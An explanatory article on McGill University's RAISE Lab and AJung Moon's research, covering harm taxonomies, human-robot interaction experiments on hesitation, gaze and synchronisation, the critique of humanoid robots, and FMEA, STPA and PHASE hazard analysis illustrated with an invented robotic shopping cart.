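# The RAISE Lab at McGill University: methods for the responsible design of robots and AI systems

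## The lab, its director and the ideas it starts from

The Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) Lab is a research group at McGill University in Montreal. Its members study how robots and AI systems change what people do and decide, and how engineers can account for those effects in their designs. AJung Moon, an experimental roboticist and associate professor in McGill's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, directs the lab. McGill University's *AJung Moon* places the lab within the university's Centre for Intelligent Machines. Moon is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The group is small, and Mila's *AJung Moon* lists two master's students, two doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher.

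The earliest projects listed by the McGill RAISE lab began in January 2020, and the lab has pursued two lines of work since that year. One is human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave towards each other, usually by experiment. From May 2020 to April 2025, a grant from NSERC, Canada's federal funder of science and engineering, supported a programme on how robots influence people. The other line of work concerns AI ethics principles, which are general aims, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, that people expect AI systems to meet. Shalaleh Rismani began asking in January 2020 how to check a system against such principles, and completed a doctorate on system safety for AI in 2025. She is first author of most of the lab's papers on hazards and measurement.

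From April 2020 to March 2022, Moon was also part of a McGill team, led by Saibal Ray, that studied how AI could guide convenience-store customers towards healthier food without invading their privacy. IVADO, a Montreal research consortium for AI, funded the project. Moon's group worries about machines influencing people, but it does not treat influence as bad in itself. The aim of the NSERC programme was to find out how to get the most benefit from that influence while protecting users from harm.

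### Moon's career and policy work

Moon earned her doctorate in engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. From 2011, she and her colleagues published experiments on robots that hesitate, much as a person does, when they and a human reach for the same object. In 2012, she and others set out plans for an online community on roboethics, the study of ethical questions about designing and using robots. The community grew into the Open Roboethics Institute, a think tank. According to Stemettes' *Meet Dr AJung Moon* (2022), it opened discussion on questions including what a robot should do and which decisions people are comfortable handing over to one.

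By 2017 Moon was running Generation R, an AI ethics consultancy at UBC. UBC (2018) names her as its founder, while UBC's *AJung Moon* names her as a co-founder. One client was Technical Safety BC, which oversees the safety of equipment such as lifts and boilers in British Columbia and was using AI to predict hazards better. Moon, Rismani and the philosopher Jason Millar wrote the ethics assessment in July 2017. Generation R and Technical Safety BC then turned it into what UBC describes as the first ethics roadmap for a software-based decision support system. Consulting of this kind tests ethical advice well because the client has a product to launch and needs to know what to change in it.

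Moon then served as a senior advisor to the United Nations Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation before she joined McGill. The Secretary-General appointed the panel in July 2018, according to the UN's *Secretary-General appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), and the panel published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the following June. Moon also sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on AI from 2019 to 2021.

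Her policy work since then has dealt with cars and weapons. In *Driving into the Loop*, Szilagyi, Millar, Moon and Rismani (2023) examined driver-assistance systems, where automation bias (the tendency to trust automated systems too much) makes it hard to settle who is liable for a crash. Lin and Moon (2021) asked whether open-source licences could help to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Much robotics software is free to download, so its writers could in principle license it on the condition that nobody builds a weapon with it. But the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on what the software is used for, and a programmer would have to discover the code inside a military system before suing.

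McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, dated 20 November 2026, announced Moon's newest post, one of six new chairs. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awards the chairs with federal money, and they provide long-term funding for research and student training. Moon was probably appointed a little before the announcement, since HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) had already reported six new chairs on 16 October. She also leads an IVADO-funded project on how AI regulation affects the Canadian robotics ecosystem. BRIAS's biographical note *AJung Moon* credits her team with contributing to Mila's process for assessing the ethics of AI work, and mentions student roboethics projects in Bangladesh that drew on it.

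### From principles to engineering decisions

Most of the lab's methods address the problem that an engineer can agree with every item on a list of AI ethics principles and still not know what to build, what to test or when to refuse to release a product.

In one of the lab's projects, for example, the team is studying a robot shopping assistant, similar to a motorised cart, that helps to pick up and carry items. It is intended to eventually help people including shoppers who are blind or visually impaired, who can struggle to find the right aisle or tell one tin from another. The researchers want to know whether shoppers feel stigmatised when using such a robot in public, and whether bystanders attach a stigma to its use.

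Suppose that a company wants to sell this cart and has promised fairness, privacy and transparency. The cart needs a camera to identify products, and the camera will also film everyone else in the aisle. Does the promise of privacy rule out filming them, or only keeping the pictures? If the cart takes spoken commands, it will understand some accents better than others. Fairness presumably means that this gap should be small, but without a stated limit, nobody can show that the cart fails to meet it. Transparency might mean that the cart should announce aloud that it is recording, but this could make a shopper who already feels stared at much more uncomfortable. Transparency would then conflict with the reason for building the cart, and the list of principles doesn't help the designer choose between them.

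The McGill RAISE lab describes the gap in similar terms. Many organisations have adopted AI ethics principles, but the field has no systematic understanding of how people assess, or should assess, whether a system follows them. The lab connects this with two bad habits that are easier to fall into when nobody can check: "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its values without changing its products, and "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss the whole subject as public relations.

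In the summer of 2020, Vivian Qiang and Moon set out to apply the checklists and recommendations of existing ethics frameworks to the products of AI start-ups, to see which ones turned up real issues. In a comparative case study published in 2023, *No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks*, Qiang, Rhim and Moon concluded that no single framework suits every case.

Principles are still useful. A company that had never heard of privacy as a design goal might not think at all about the people in the background of its pictures. General wording also lets very different organisations sign the same document, which helps when governments write rules. But after they agree, the engineering work still has to be done. McGill University contrasts AI and robotics with aviation and car manufacturing, which are used to evaluating a whole system before anyone uses it. AI and robotics still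 lack widely adopted methods for doing so, and much of the lab's work borrows from those older industries.

### Harm, hazard and loss

The borrowing starts with vocabulary. Engineers and ethicists often mean different things by "harm", and the lab's methods depend on distinguishing it from two related terms.

A *harm* is an adverse experience that people or communities suffer because a system is in use. This definition follows *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which describes "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. A system can cause harm without a fault. If the cart does exactly what its makers specified and the shopper goes home humiliated, the shopper has been harmed, though a conventional failure report would list no failure.

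A *hazard* is a state of a system that could lead to harm. The term comes from system safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. Engineers like to work with hazards because a hazard can come and go without harming anyone, so they can look for it before anyone is hurt.

In hazard analysis, a *loss* is the violation of something a stakeholder values, such as life, privacy or time. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then identify the hazards that could cause them.

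An example with invented figures shows how the terms fit together. The loss is injury to a shopper, and the cart moves at a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react, it covers 0.36 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.72 metres (the square of the speed, divided by twice the deceleration), so the cart needs 1.08 metres to stop. Its sensors, however, detect a crouching child only at 0.9 metres. The cart is therefore in a hazardous state whenever it moves at full speed in an aisle where a child might crouch, even if no child is there. The harm is the collision. With real figures, a designer would know to slow the cart to about 1 metre per second, which reduces the stopping distance to 0.8 metres, or to buy better sensors.

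Collisions are the easy case because a team can measure quantities such as a robot's stopping distance. Stigma has no comparable measure, so a team that wants to treat humiliation or exclusion with the same discipline must first specify which harms it is looking for. A taxonomy helps with this.

### Five kinds of harm

Shelby and colleagues based their classification of harms on a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has written on a topic. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, one was at the Australian National University, and two, Rismani and Moon, were at McGill. They presented the work in Montreal in August 2023. The team found 85 articles by searching a large computing database, and 125 more by following up citations and searching the output of other organisations. They excluded 38, which left 172 articles and frameworks. Two researchers independently recorded how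 each one described harm, and the team then grouped the descriptions in three rounds, ending with five main types.

| Kind of harm | What happens | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes to rent or buy |
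| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups than for others | Speech recognisers show a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or communities, or weakens a person's sense of control | A woman's former partner keeps appearing where she is, and she learns that a second person is using her car's app |
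| Social system | Effects build up across a whole society | Bots spread propaganda and create the illusion that many people agree |

The shopping cart could cause every one of these. A cart that mishears some accents delivers a worse service, and its users have to make an extra effort, as speakers in the studies under review did when they changed how they talked to suit a machine. If a relative can see the cart's record of where it has been, they can track the shopper's movements. The social-system harms are the hardest to see from inside a design team, because no single cart produces them. A supermarket chain that buys a thousand carts might stop employing the staff who used to walk round with blind customers, and only someone looking at many shops would notice that this help had gone.

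Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles. Alienation appears twice, once as a representational harm (the system ignores who you are) and once as a quality-of-service harm (you feel shut out when it fails to understand you). There is therefore usually little point in arguing over which category a harm belongs in. The list is more useful as a set of prompts for asking whether a product could cause each kind of harm, and to whom.

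The five types of harm also differ in precision. The first round of coding produced 14 codes for representational harm, 11 for allocative harm and 10 for quality-of-service harm, compared with 66 for interpersonal harm and 68 for social-system harm. The researchers took the names of the three narrower types from well-known work in machine learning and developed the two broad ones while sorting their material. "Interpersonal harm" is too broad to be very informative in a team's report, so the team needs to specify the sub-type: loss of agency or control, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, or privacy violation.

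The review records harms that researchers have described, so it does not show how often each harm happens or how bad it is. The review notes that its sources are mainly academic and lean towards Eurocentric views, and that the work of community advocates is missing. It also warns that people who use its list may stop imagining harms that are not on it.

Roboticists should also use the review with care because it covers algorithmic systems in general and has no separate heading for bodily injury. Injury is probably the first worry of anyone building a heavy moving machine, but the review lists collisions only as an example of diminished health and well-being, a sub-type of interpersonal harm. A team designing a cart that rolls among shoppers should put collisions at the top of its list.

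## Deciding and testing how a robot should behave around people

A robotic shopping cart should obviously stop before it hits a child, but most decisions about how it moves among people are less clear. For example, designers have to decide whether the cart or a shopper should go first when both reach a narrow aisle, and whether that should change if the shopper is on crutches. Moon and her colleagues have asked people what behaviour they would accept, and have also built behaviours into robots and measured how people respond. A design team needs to do both, because a shopper can approve of a behaviour in a survey and still find it unnerving in an aisle.

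### Asking people what the robot should do

*The Open Roboethics Initiative and the Elevator-Riding Robot* (Moon, Calisgan and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attempt by the online community that became the Open Roboethics Institute. In its scenario, a delivery robot and a person both want to use an elevator that doesn't have room for both. The researchers asked members of the public online how appropriate different robot responses would be, varying the urgency of the delivery and the person's situation. The robot could give way, insist on going first, explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry, or do nothing.

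People generally wanted the robot to give way, but for an urgent delivery they preferred the conversation. The team then programmed a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, with rules that matched each set of circumstances to the response people preferred.

This method lets anyone trace the robot's behaviour back to a question and its answers, and object to either. But the survey was a pilot with online volunteers, who judged a robot from a description without meeting one. The method also quickly becomes unwieldy as a team considers more factors. Two levels of urgency, three kinds of passenger and two starting positions make 12 scenes to ask about. Adding five possible relationships between the passenger and the robot's owner, and four types of building, makes 240.

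The lab later gave the design problem to outside teams through the Roboethics to Design and Development competition, which Rhim, Lin and colleagues describe in *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022). They worked out how a household robot should deal with ethically sensitive requests to fetch things. For example, if a teenager asks for a beer, the robot could refuse, check with a parent, or bring the beer and tell the parent afterwards. These options give different weight to the teenager's privacy and the parent's authority. A survey could show which option is most popular, but a competing team has to make one work, which means deciding how the robot identifies who is asking and what it does when no parent answers.

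Such a contest is harder to judge than a robot football match, which produces a score. Two teams can disagree about what the robot should do about the beer and both build a defensible robot, so judges have to assess the reasoning behind a design as well as whether the robot carries it out. The title of a related workshop paper, *Not Too Abstract, Not Too Absolute* (Rhim and Moon, 2022), is a fair description of the guidance a team needs. A team can't program "respect privacy" because it is too abstract, while a rule such as "never report what a family member asks for" is too absolute for a home with a toddler.

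The lab has also turned this kind of exercise into a school lesson that uses everyday social dilemmas to show how choices about a robot's behaviour raise ethical questions. The team taught it to high-school students in Montreal and, according to Mila, observed that it encouraged critical thinking without requiring advanced technical knowledge. This is the team's own judgement, so it is weak evidence of how much the students learned.

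The lab's recent work on robots in homes suggests that fixed rules and simple polls are both inadequate. In an exploratory design workshop, published in March 2026, researchers asked 90 students from Mexico what a domestic robot may appropriately do. The study focused on secondary users, people who aren't expected to own the robot but would deal with it every day. According to *Rachel Ruddy*, Mila's profile of one of the researchers, judgements depended on context, roles, relationships and individual boundaries, and could differ between primary and secondary users. The researchers ask designers to treat appropriateness as a matter of degree that can change, instead of sorting behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable.

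A robot that collects laundry from bedrooms illustrates this problem for polling. If 80 out of 100 owners approve, a designer might program it to enter any bedroom with an open door. But a lodger who didn't buy the robot may object to its camera in her room, even if she would happily let it into the kitchen. Polling more owners would make the 80% figure more precise but would still leave out her view. The workshop is also limited because its participants were students from one country. Their responses can show that judgements vary, but not how they vary among older people or in other cultures.

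Broad consultation is still useful at the start of a project. In *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) used an exhibit that needed little supervision to gather views on robots' decisions, and concluded that such formats can reveal what people expect of robots. A team could use the answers to identify behaviours that almost everyone rejects and those that people disagree about. It could then make the disputed behaviours adjustable, so that the lodger can set a limit for her own room.

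### Robots that hesitate

Once a team has chosen a behaviour, it has to find out whether people understand it. Moon's longest-running example, which she began at UBC, is about two people reaching for the same object. Often one of them jerks to a stop, and the other takes it without a word. Moon and her colleagues wanted a robot arm to give way just as clearly.

In *Did You See It Hesitate?* (2011), Moon, Parker and colleagues first recorded people hesitating as they reached for an object, then simplified the path of the movement and had a robot arm with six joints trace it. People who watched the arm saw hesitation in its movement too. Because a copied path fits only one reach, the researchers then used their recordings to derive a general pattern, the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, which a robot can apply to longer and shorter reaches. It describes how the hand speeds up towards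 the object, brakes sharply and draws back.

In an ordinary safety stop, by contrast, the arm brakes and stays where it is, perhaps still hovering over the object, and the person has to guess whether it is waiting, has broken down or is about to move again. In a fast-paced experiment for *Design and Impact of Hesitation Gestures* (2013), Moon and her colleagues had people work with a robot that responded to conflicts either by hesitating or by stopping abruptly. Participants recognised the hesitations and could tell them apart from abrupt stops. But the researchers did not find sufficient evidence that hesitating improved people's opinion of the robot or helped the pair perform the task.

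The gesture communicated what its designers intended, but on the team's measures the simpler stop did about as well. This result is valuable because a roboticist who had tested only whether people understood the gesture would have overestimated its benefit.

The 2013 gesture was also limited to letting the robot give way. People sometimes use hesitation to negotiate who goes first. One person starts forward, pauses, watches the other and starts again. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, extracted the features of these exchanges and built a program that generates similar movements. In their experiment, a robot that made these movements worked better than one that merely stopped. A robot that negotiates will sometimes go first, though, so its designers must again decide when it should, as they did with the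 elevator.

A robot can also use its gaze to influence what people do without giving them instructions. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing* (2014), by Moon, Troniak and colleagues, a PR2 robot handed water bottles to 102 people. When the robot turned its head towards where the handover would happen, people reached for the bottle significantly earlier than when it gave no such cue.

### Falling into rhythm with a robot

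People can also respond to a robot's movement without meaning to. Two people walking together often fall into step, an example of entrainment, in which one rhythm synchronizes with another. Zhu, Wong and Moon (2025) studied entrainment between people and robots in *Did You Notice? Unveiling Robot-Induced Synchronization in Human-Robot Interaction*. Whether people notice the effect is important for ethics as well as psychology, because it is hard to resist an influence you aren't aware of.

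Other groups' experiments suggest that the effect is real. Popular Science's *Humans are so social that we try to fit in with robots* describes one in which people first moved their arms however they liked near a moving robot, then tried to match its rhythm. For comparison, they also moved freely while wearing a blindfold and headphones. Almost all of them eventually matched the robot's beat, and most noticed themselves doing so. The exception was a dancer who kept moving off the beat. One of the researchers, Mostafaoui, thought she was avoiding the robot's rhythm on purpose, which would mean that a person who is aware of the robot's influence can resist it.

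Lund University Humanities Lab's *Social robots and bodily synchronisation* reports body-tracking data in which people moved more in time with a person they were mirroring than with a robot. Synchrony with the robot grew over time, however, and was associated with greater comfort. Synchrony could be a cause of that comfort or a result of it. Either way, a short laboratory session could underestimate how much a robot influences someone who works beside it all day.

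### The robot and the croissant

A robot may affect what people think of the things it handles. Customers rarely see the machines that mass-produce their food, but they can see a robot handling pastries behind a counter. In *Would the Robot Cheapen Your Croissant?*, Moon and her colleagues ask whether seeing the robot lowers the value of an otherwise artisanal product. According to Mila, they ran an experiment outside the laboratory to explore how a robot's interaction with customers affects perceptions of food quality, service and brand. It makes sense to separate these perceptions, because a customer might find the service amusing and still think less of the croissant.

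Research elsewhere gives reasons both for and against expecting trouble. Toronto Metropolitan University (2025) reports a study in which diners said they would pay an average of US$11.16 for a salad bowl made by a person but US$9.43 for an identical one presented as robot-made. Professor Taylor of the same university attributes the reluctance to a "love chasm", the missing sense of warmth and care that people associate with food made by humans. However, people may not spend what they say they would, and the result for salads may not apply to croissants.

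*Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (2022) has sales data from a real shop. On days when robots promoted the bakery's goods, average daily sales were about 139% of the previous year's level, compared with 113% on days without them. The number of customers was almost the same in both cases, at about 116% of the previous year's level. The difference came from sales per customer, which were about 118% of the earlier level with the robots and 97% without. The paper calls these figures increases, but they are consistent with each other only as percentages of the earlier level.

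The two findings are compatible because the bakery's robots sold the food, while the salad study presented a robot as making it. Customers may enjoy the novelty of a robot selling food but still want a person to make it, and the novelty may wear off. A shop owner would need to know whether the robot will sell food or make it before using either number as a forecast.

Moon has given practical advice on this too. In 2023 the owners of Mamie Clafoutis, a Montreal bakery chain, wanted to make a new branch contactless and fully automated. According to McGill Reporter's *McGill teams with Mamie Clafoutis to create the bakery of the future*, Moon, Saibal Ray and James Clark kept asking whether customers really wanted this. A student then spent seven months studying the chain and found that people were losing patience while queuing to pay and waiting for coffee. The owners automated those two steps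 and kept staff to advise customers.

### People who did not choose the robot

A robot usually affects more people than the one using it. Telepresence robots, which carry a video call around on wheels, have a remote "pilot" and people who share the room with the robot. This raises the question of whether a colleague pushing the robot out of the way is like moving a chair or more like shoving the pilot. Lin, Rhim and Moon (2023) report in *Less Than Human* that different users of these robots expect different social norms. If a company introduces the robots to include remote staff, the pilots could therefore expect a status in the room that their colleagues don't give them.

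The shopping cart raises the same problem from the user's side. Akiyama, Wong and Moon discussed stigma and service robots in a 2024 workshop paper, and Akiyama's master's thesis at McGill, *Visible Legitimacy*, examines the topic from both users' and observers' perspectives. These perspectives can differ. A blind shopper may feel watched when nobody is judging her, or feel fine while bystanders wonder why she needs a machine. A less conspicuous cart might ease her discomfort, but addressing the bystanders' attitudes may require something other than changing the cart.

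### Trust and manipulation

Trust in a robot often goes wrong because people's expectations don't match what it can do. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, including Moon, examined this mismatch in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* (2020). People form expectations from what they can see and hear. If the shopping cart speaks fluently, a shopper may assume that it understands everything she says and can tell her whether the milk is out of date. If she relies on it and it gets this wrong, she may stop trusting it even to find the right aisle, which it does well. It would be worse if nothing visibly went wrong, because she would keep relying on an ability that the cart lacks.

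Designers therefore need to aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the robot has shown it can do. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and many co-authors, including Moon, 2025) warns against overtrust. The cart could tell users at the start that it cannot read dates, and alert them when its identification of a tin is uncertain. However, a machine that keeps announcing its limits is tiresome and may sell badly.

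Robots influence people through their bodies as well as through expectations. Moon, Rismani and Van der Loos (2021) argue in *Ethics of Corporeal, Co-Present Robots as Agents of Influence* that the ethics of robots involves more than the ethics of the AI inside them. People respond to things that share their space, and even a robot with very simple software can stand close to them, touch them or block their way.

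A robot can change what somebody does without manipulating them. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew the reason for it. The PR2 that looked towards the handover point gave a cue that was in plain sight and helped the person take the bottle, and most people would still take it if they knew why the robot had turned its head. Suppose instead that a warehouse robot passes parcels to a worker and slowly quickens its rhythm, because its owner knows that people tend to keep time with it. The worker ends up packing faster for somebody else's benefit, without having agreed to, and might well slow down if told why the robot had sped up.

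The test is hard to apply when a system is meant partly to benefit the people it influences. If a store steers customers towards healthier food, some would be grateful, but others would resent it once they knew. Telling customers what the system does and letting them switch it off removes much of the objection, but may also make the steering less effective.

### The argument over humanoids

Nearly all of these problems are worse when the robot looks like a person. In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue that the case for human-shaped robots does not yet justify the enthusiasm for them. The paper is a critique by 12 researchers and reports no new experiment. They acknowledge that they mainly represent the Global North and rich Western research settings.

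Their objection about trust builds on the work on expectations. A humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures lead people to read it as they would read another person, so they may trust it before it has proved reliable. Someone who believes the robot understands may stand too close or be slow to step in when it malfunctions. The robot may also be recording someone while making eye contact with them. The paper calls the result a "consent illusion", because a person who joins in the conversation seems to have agreed to the recording.

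Some of the objections are mechanical. A two-legged robot uses a lot of power just to stay upright, and it can fall on someone, a risk that existing standards for mobile and industrial robots do not adequately cover. Many humanoids now run on models that turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movement. Lemaignan and colleagues point out that training such a model on safe examples does not guarantee safe actions in unfamiliar conditions, and that more data reduces the risk but does not remove it. They want separate safeguards that check the robot's actions as it runs. They also criticize developers for reusing the same software in factories and in care for older people without systematically checking it for each setting.

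Promoters of humanoid robots argue that workplaces are already built for human bodies, so a human-shaped machine can take over jobs without the workplace being rebuilt. They also expect one general-purpose humanoid to do everything a person can, replacing many specialised machines. Prices have fallen enough to make experiments affordable. A humanoid comparable to one that might have cost millions of dollars a decade earlier was priced at $16,000 in 2025. The critics accept that robots for autistic children benefit from a humanlike form, but they found few other established uses. Agility Robotics' bin-handling robot was a rare example of a humanoid with a specific job.

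Moon's own experiments partly support the other side. People understood the hesitating arm because it moved as a person would, and the PR2's turning head helped them take the bottle sooner. But the arm had no face and the PR2 had no legs, so designers can borrow a human movement where it helps people understand a machine without copying the rest of the human body.

The critique would be stronger if it separated the harms of human shape from those of robots in general. A wheeled cart with a camera also films bystanders, and any machine that replaces a cleaner puts the cleaner out of work. Most falls come from having legs, so a humanoid torso on a wheeled base would avoid them. The worry about misplaced trust is most closely tied to human likeness, and it would remain even if engineers solved the problems of balance and power. For a given job, a team could compare a humanoid with the simplest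 machine that can do the work, and check whether people overestimate what either can do.

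## Finding hazards before a system is used

Once a design team has decided how its product should behave, it has to work out what could go wrong when people use it. The team can draw on more than 200 published AI ethics frameworks, which range from short checklists to processes that take days. Few of them come with evidence that they work.

### Comparing ethics frameworks

*No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks* (Qiang, Rhim and Moon, 2023) applies four frameworks to one product, a Montreal start-up's system that recommends depression treatments to physicians. The system was still in clinical trials. The researchers interviewed six people who worked with the company and six potential patients, read the company's documents, and used the same information to complete each framework.

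| Framework | Publisher | What the assessor does | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit | Open Roboethics Institute | Follows 11 steps, including interviews with stakeholders | About 20 hours |
| Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group | Answers a checklist of 60 questions | About 9 hours |
| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | San Francisco's data science team and partners | Answers open questions and rates risks on a worksheet | About 4 hours |
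| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government of Canada | Answers 81 scored questions online | 90 minutes |

All four assessments had a "feel-good factor", so a company's satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether an assessment found anything. Some frameworks were better for finding problems and others for tracking them, and Qiang and colleagues recommend combining them at different stages of development. They also criticise vague results. From the Canadian questionnaire, for example, a company can learn that its product has "moderate impacts" on people's rights, but not what to change.

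The times are only a rough guide, because one researcher with a limited technical background applied all four frameworks to a single product. The team was not a neutral judge of the slowest toolkit, which came from the think tank that grew out of Moon's online community.

To connect ethical risks with particular design decisions, the lab used two methods that safety engineers have long applied to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

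### Scoring failures with FMEA

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each part or step can fail and ranks the failures by score. A team works through it as follows:

1. List the product's functions, or the steps of a process.
2. List the ways in which each one could fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
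5. Identify the controls that could catch the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the scores: risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.
7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used the car industry's scales, which give a detection score of 10 to the failures that a team is least likely to detect. The lab's paper on its interviews with practitioners describes the scale the other way round, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to detect.

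Engineers usually apply FMEA to technical faults such as a burst tyre. Rismani and Moon proposed a social version in 2021. In a 2022 talk, *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*, Rismani described how it combines FMEA with Jason Millar's concept of social failure modes, in which a product breaks the norms of the people around it.

Here is how a team might score three failures of a robotic shopping cart for blind customers. The scores are invented.

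| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart hits someone | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The cart reads out purchases where others can hear | 6 | 7 | 5 | 210 |
| The cart makes people stare at the shopper | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |

The social version has put two problems on the list that a conventional FMEA would probably miss, including the stigma that the lab is studying separately. But it ranks physical injury last. That is defensible if the cart already has good sensors and brakes, because the team may then achieve more by addressing the stares. However, a trivial problem could get the same score of 54 as physical injury. For example, a cart that sometimes announces the wrong special offer could score 3 × 3 × 6.

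The problem is that the method multiplies ranks as if they were measurements. A severity of 9 is worse than a 6, but nobody has shown that it is one and a half times as bad. The order can also depend on a single guess. If the team interviews shoppers and decides that stares are easier to detect than it thought, it might cut the detection score from 8 to 4. The product then falls to 160, and reading out purchases becomes the top priority. A sensible precaution is to deal first with every failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its product, and use the products only to rank the rest.

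Social failures are especially hard to score. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports one research scientist's comment that for some ethical concerns you don't know whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%. Multiplying such a guess by two other numbers makes it look more precise than it is.

### Tracing hazards with STPA

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for hazards in how people, organisations and machines control one another. It does not use scores. Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it in the early 2000s, when software was making it harder to explain accidents as a chain of broken parts and human errors. She and John Thomas later wrote the standard handbook.

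After listing losses and hazards, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A *controller* can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It sends *control actions* down to whatever it controls and receives *feedback* from it. It also has a *process model*, its working picture of the situation, which may be wrong.

Next, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act wrongly, act at the wrong time, stop too soon, or continue for too long. Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could cause each unsafe action.

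Applied to the invented shopping cart, the analysis might run like this:

1. **Loss and hazard.** The loss is the shopper's privacy. The hazard is that bystanders can hear what she is buying.
2. **Control diagram.** The cart's software controls the loudspeaker, and its control action is to name a product aloud. The shopper gives the cart spoken commands.
3. **Unsafe control action.** The cart names a product while another customer is within earshot.
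4. **Loss scenario.** The cart receives no feedback about who is nearby, so it speaks as though the shopper were alone.

This leads to a design requirement that the cart not name a purchase aloud unless it has established that nobody else can hear. The team could use the cart's camera to look for bystanders, but filming them is already a privacy problem. A headset would avoid this, but it would have to leave her ears open because many blind people rely on their hearing to get around.

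FMEA gave the same problem a score of 210. STPA identifies the missing feedback and suggests what to build, but it doesn't show whether the team should fix this hazard before the others.

### Both methods on an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* contains the lab's most direct comparison of FMEA and STPA. It studies text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, and their use by professional artists. Rismani and colleagues from McGill and Google Research held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a product, and using the product to make a film storyboard.

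Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, not counting the workshops and interviews. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each. The lists overlap, and the researchers did not try to make them complete.

Some of the findings were familiar, such as filters that let sexual images into the training data. Others were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also delete new English words, many of which start in marginalised communities. The model could then fail to interpret prompts from artists in those communities. The researchers found this problem with both methods.

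STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the ethics staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late to be useful. An FMEA of the filters would probably miss this, because the filters could work exactly as the product team specified.

The analysts didn't need to know how the image model worked internally, which is useful for a company that buys its model from someone else. But none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their results mainly against published research. That check can show that a hazard is already known, but not whether a new one is real or how many hazards the analysts missed.

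### PHASE: adapting STPA to AI

Based on the comparison, the lab chose to build on STPA because it was more structured and better accounted for how companies develop their products. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to two medical systems as well as the storyboarding case. They wrote up the changes STPA needed as the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline with instructions and a worked example.

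One medical system, under development at a Dutch hospital, uses linear regression to estimate whether a preterm infant is developing late-onset sepsis before doctors suspect it. A doctor decides how to respond to the warning. The other system, from Canadian researchers, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas without a person approving each one. The analysts divided each of the three cases into three parts, such as data collection, model development and use, and drew a control diagram for each part.

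Analysts using the PHASE guideline consider three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses include an infant's death, and performance-related losses include wasted time and damage to a doctor's reputation. Sociotechnical losses include the loss of patient privacy or of an artist's creativity, and analysts can use the lab's taxonomy of harms to look for more. The suggested number of losses is four to six, with a maximum of ten.

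PHASE also focuses the analysis on how a system is developed and used, because developers have much more control over their data and design choices than over what a model learns. In the sepsis case, this meant examining the hospital records, where some measurements might exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those measurements could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness, which would make it useless as an early warning.

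In PHASE's control diagrams, a component can change roles. If doctors are free to ignore a sepsis alarm, they sit above it in the diagram and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm moves to the top and becomes a controller. A hospital could therefore create new hazards by changing its policy, even if the software stays the same.

Identifying unsafe control actions was the step that needed the least adaptation. In the three cases, these actions came from malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and failures of communication. An insulin pump might release too little insulin, a developer might set a filter's threshold badly, or a team might receive incomplete safety requirements.

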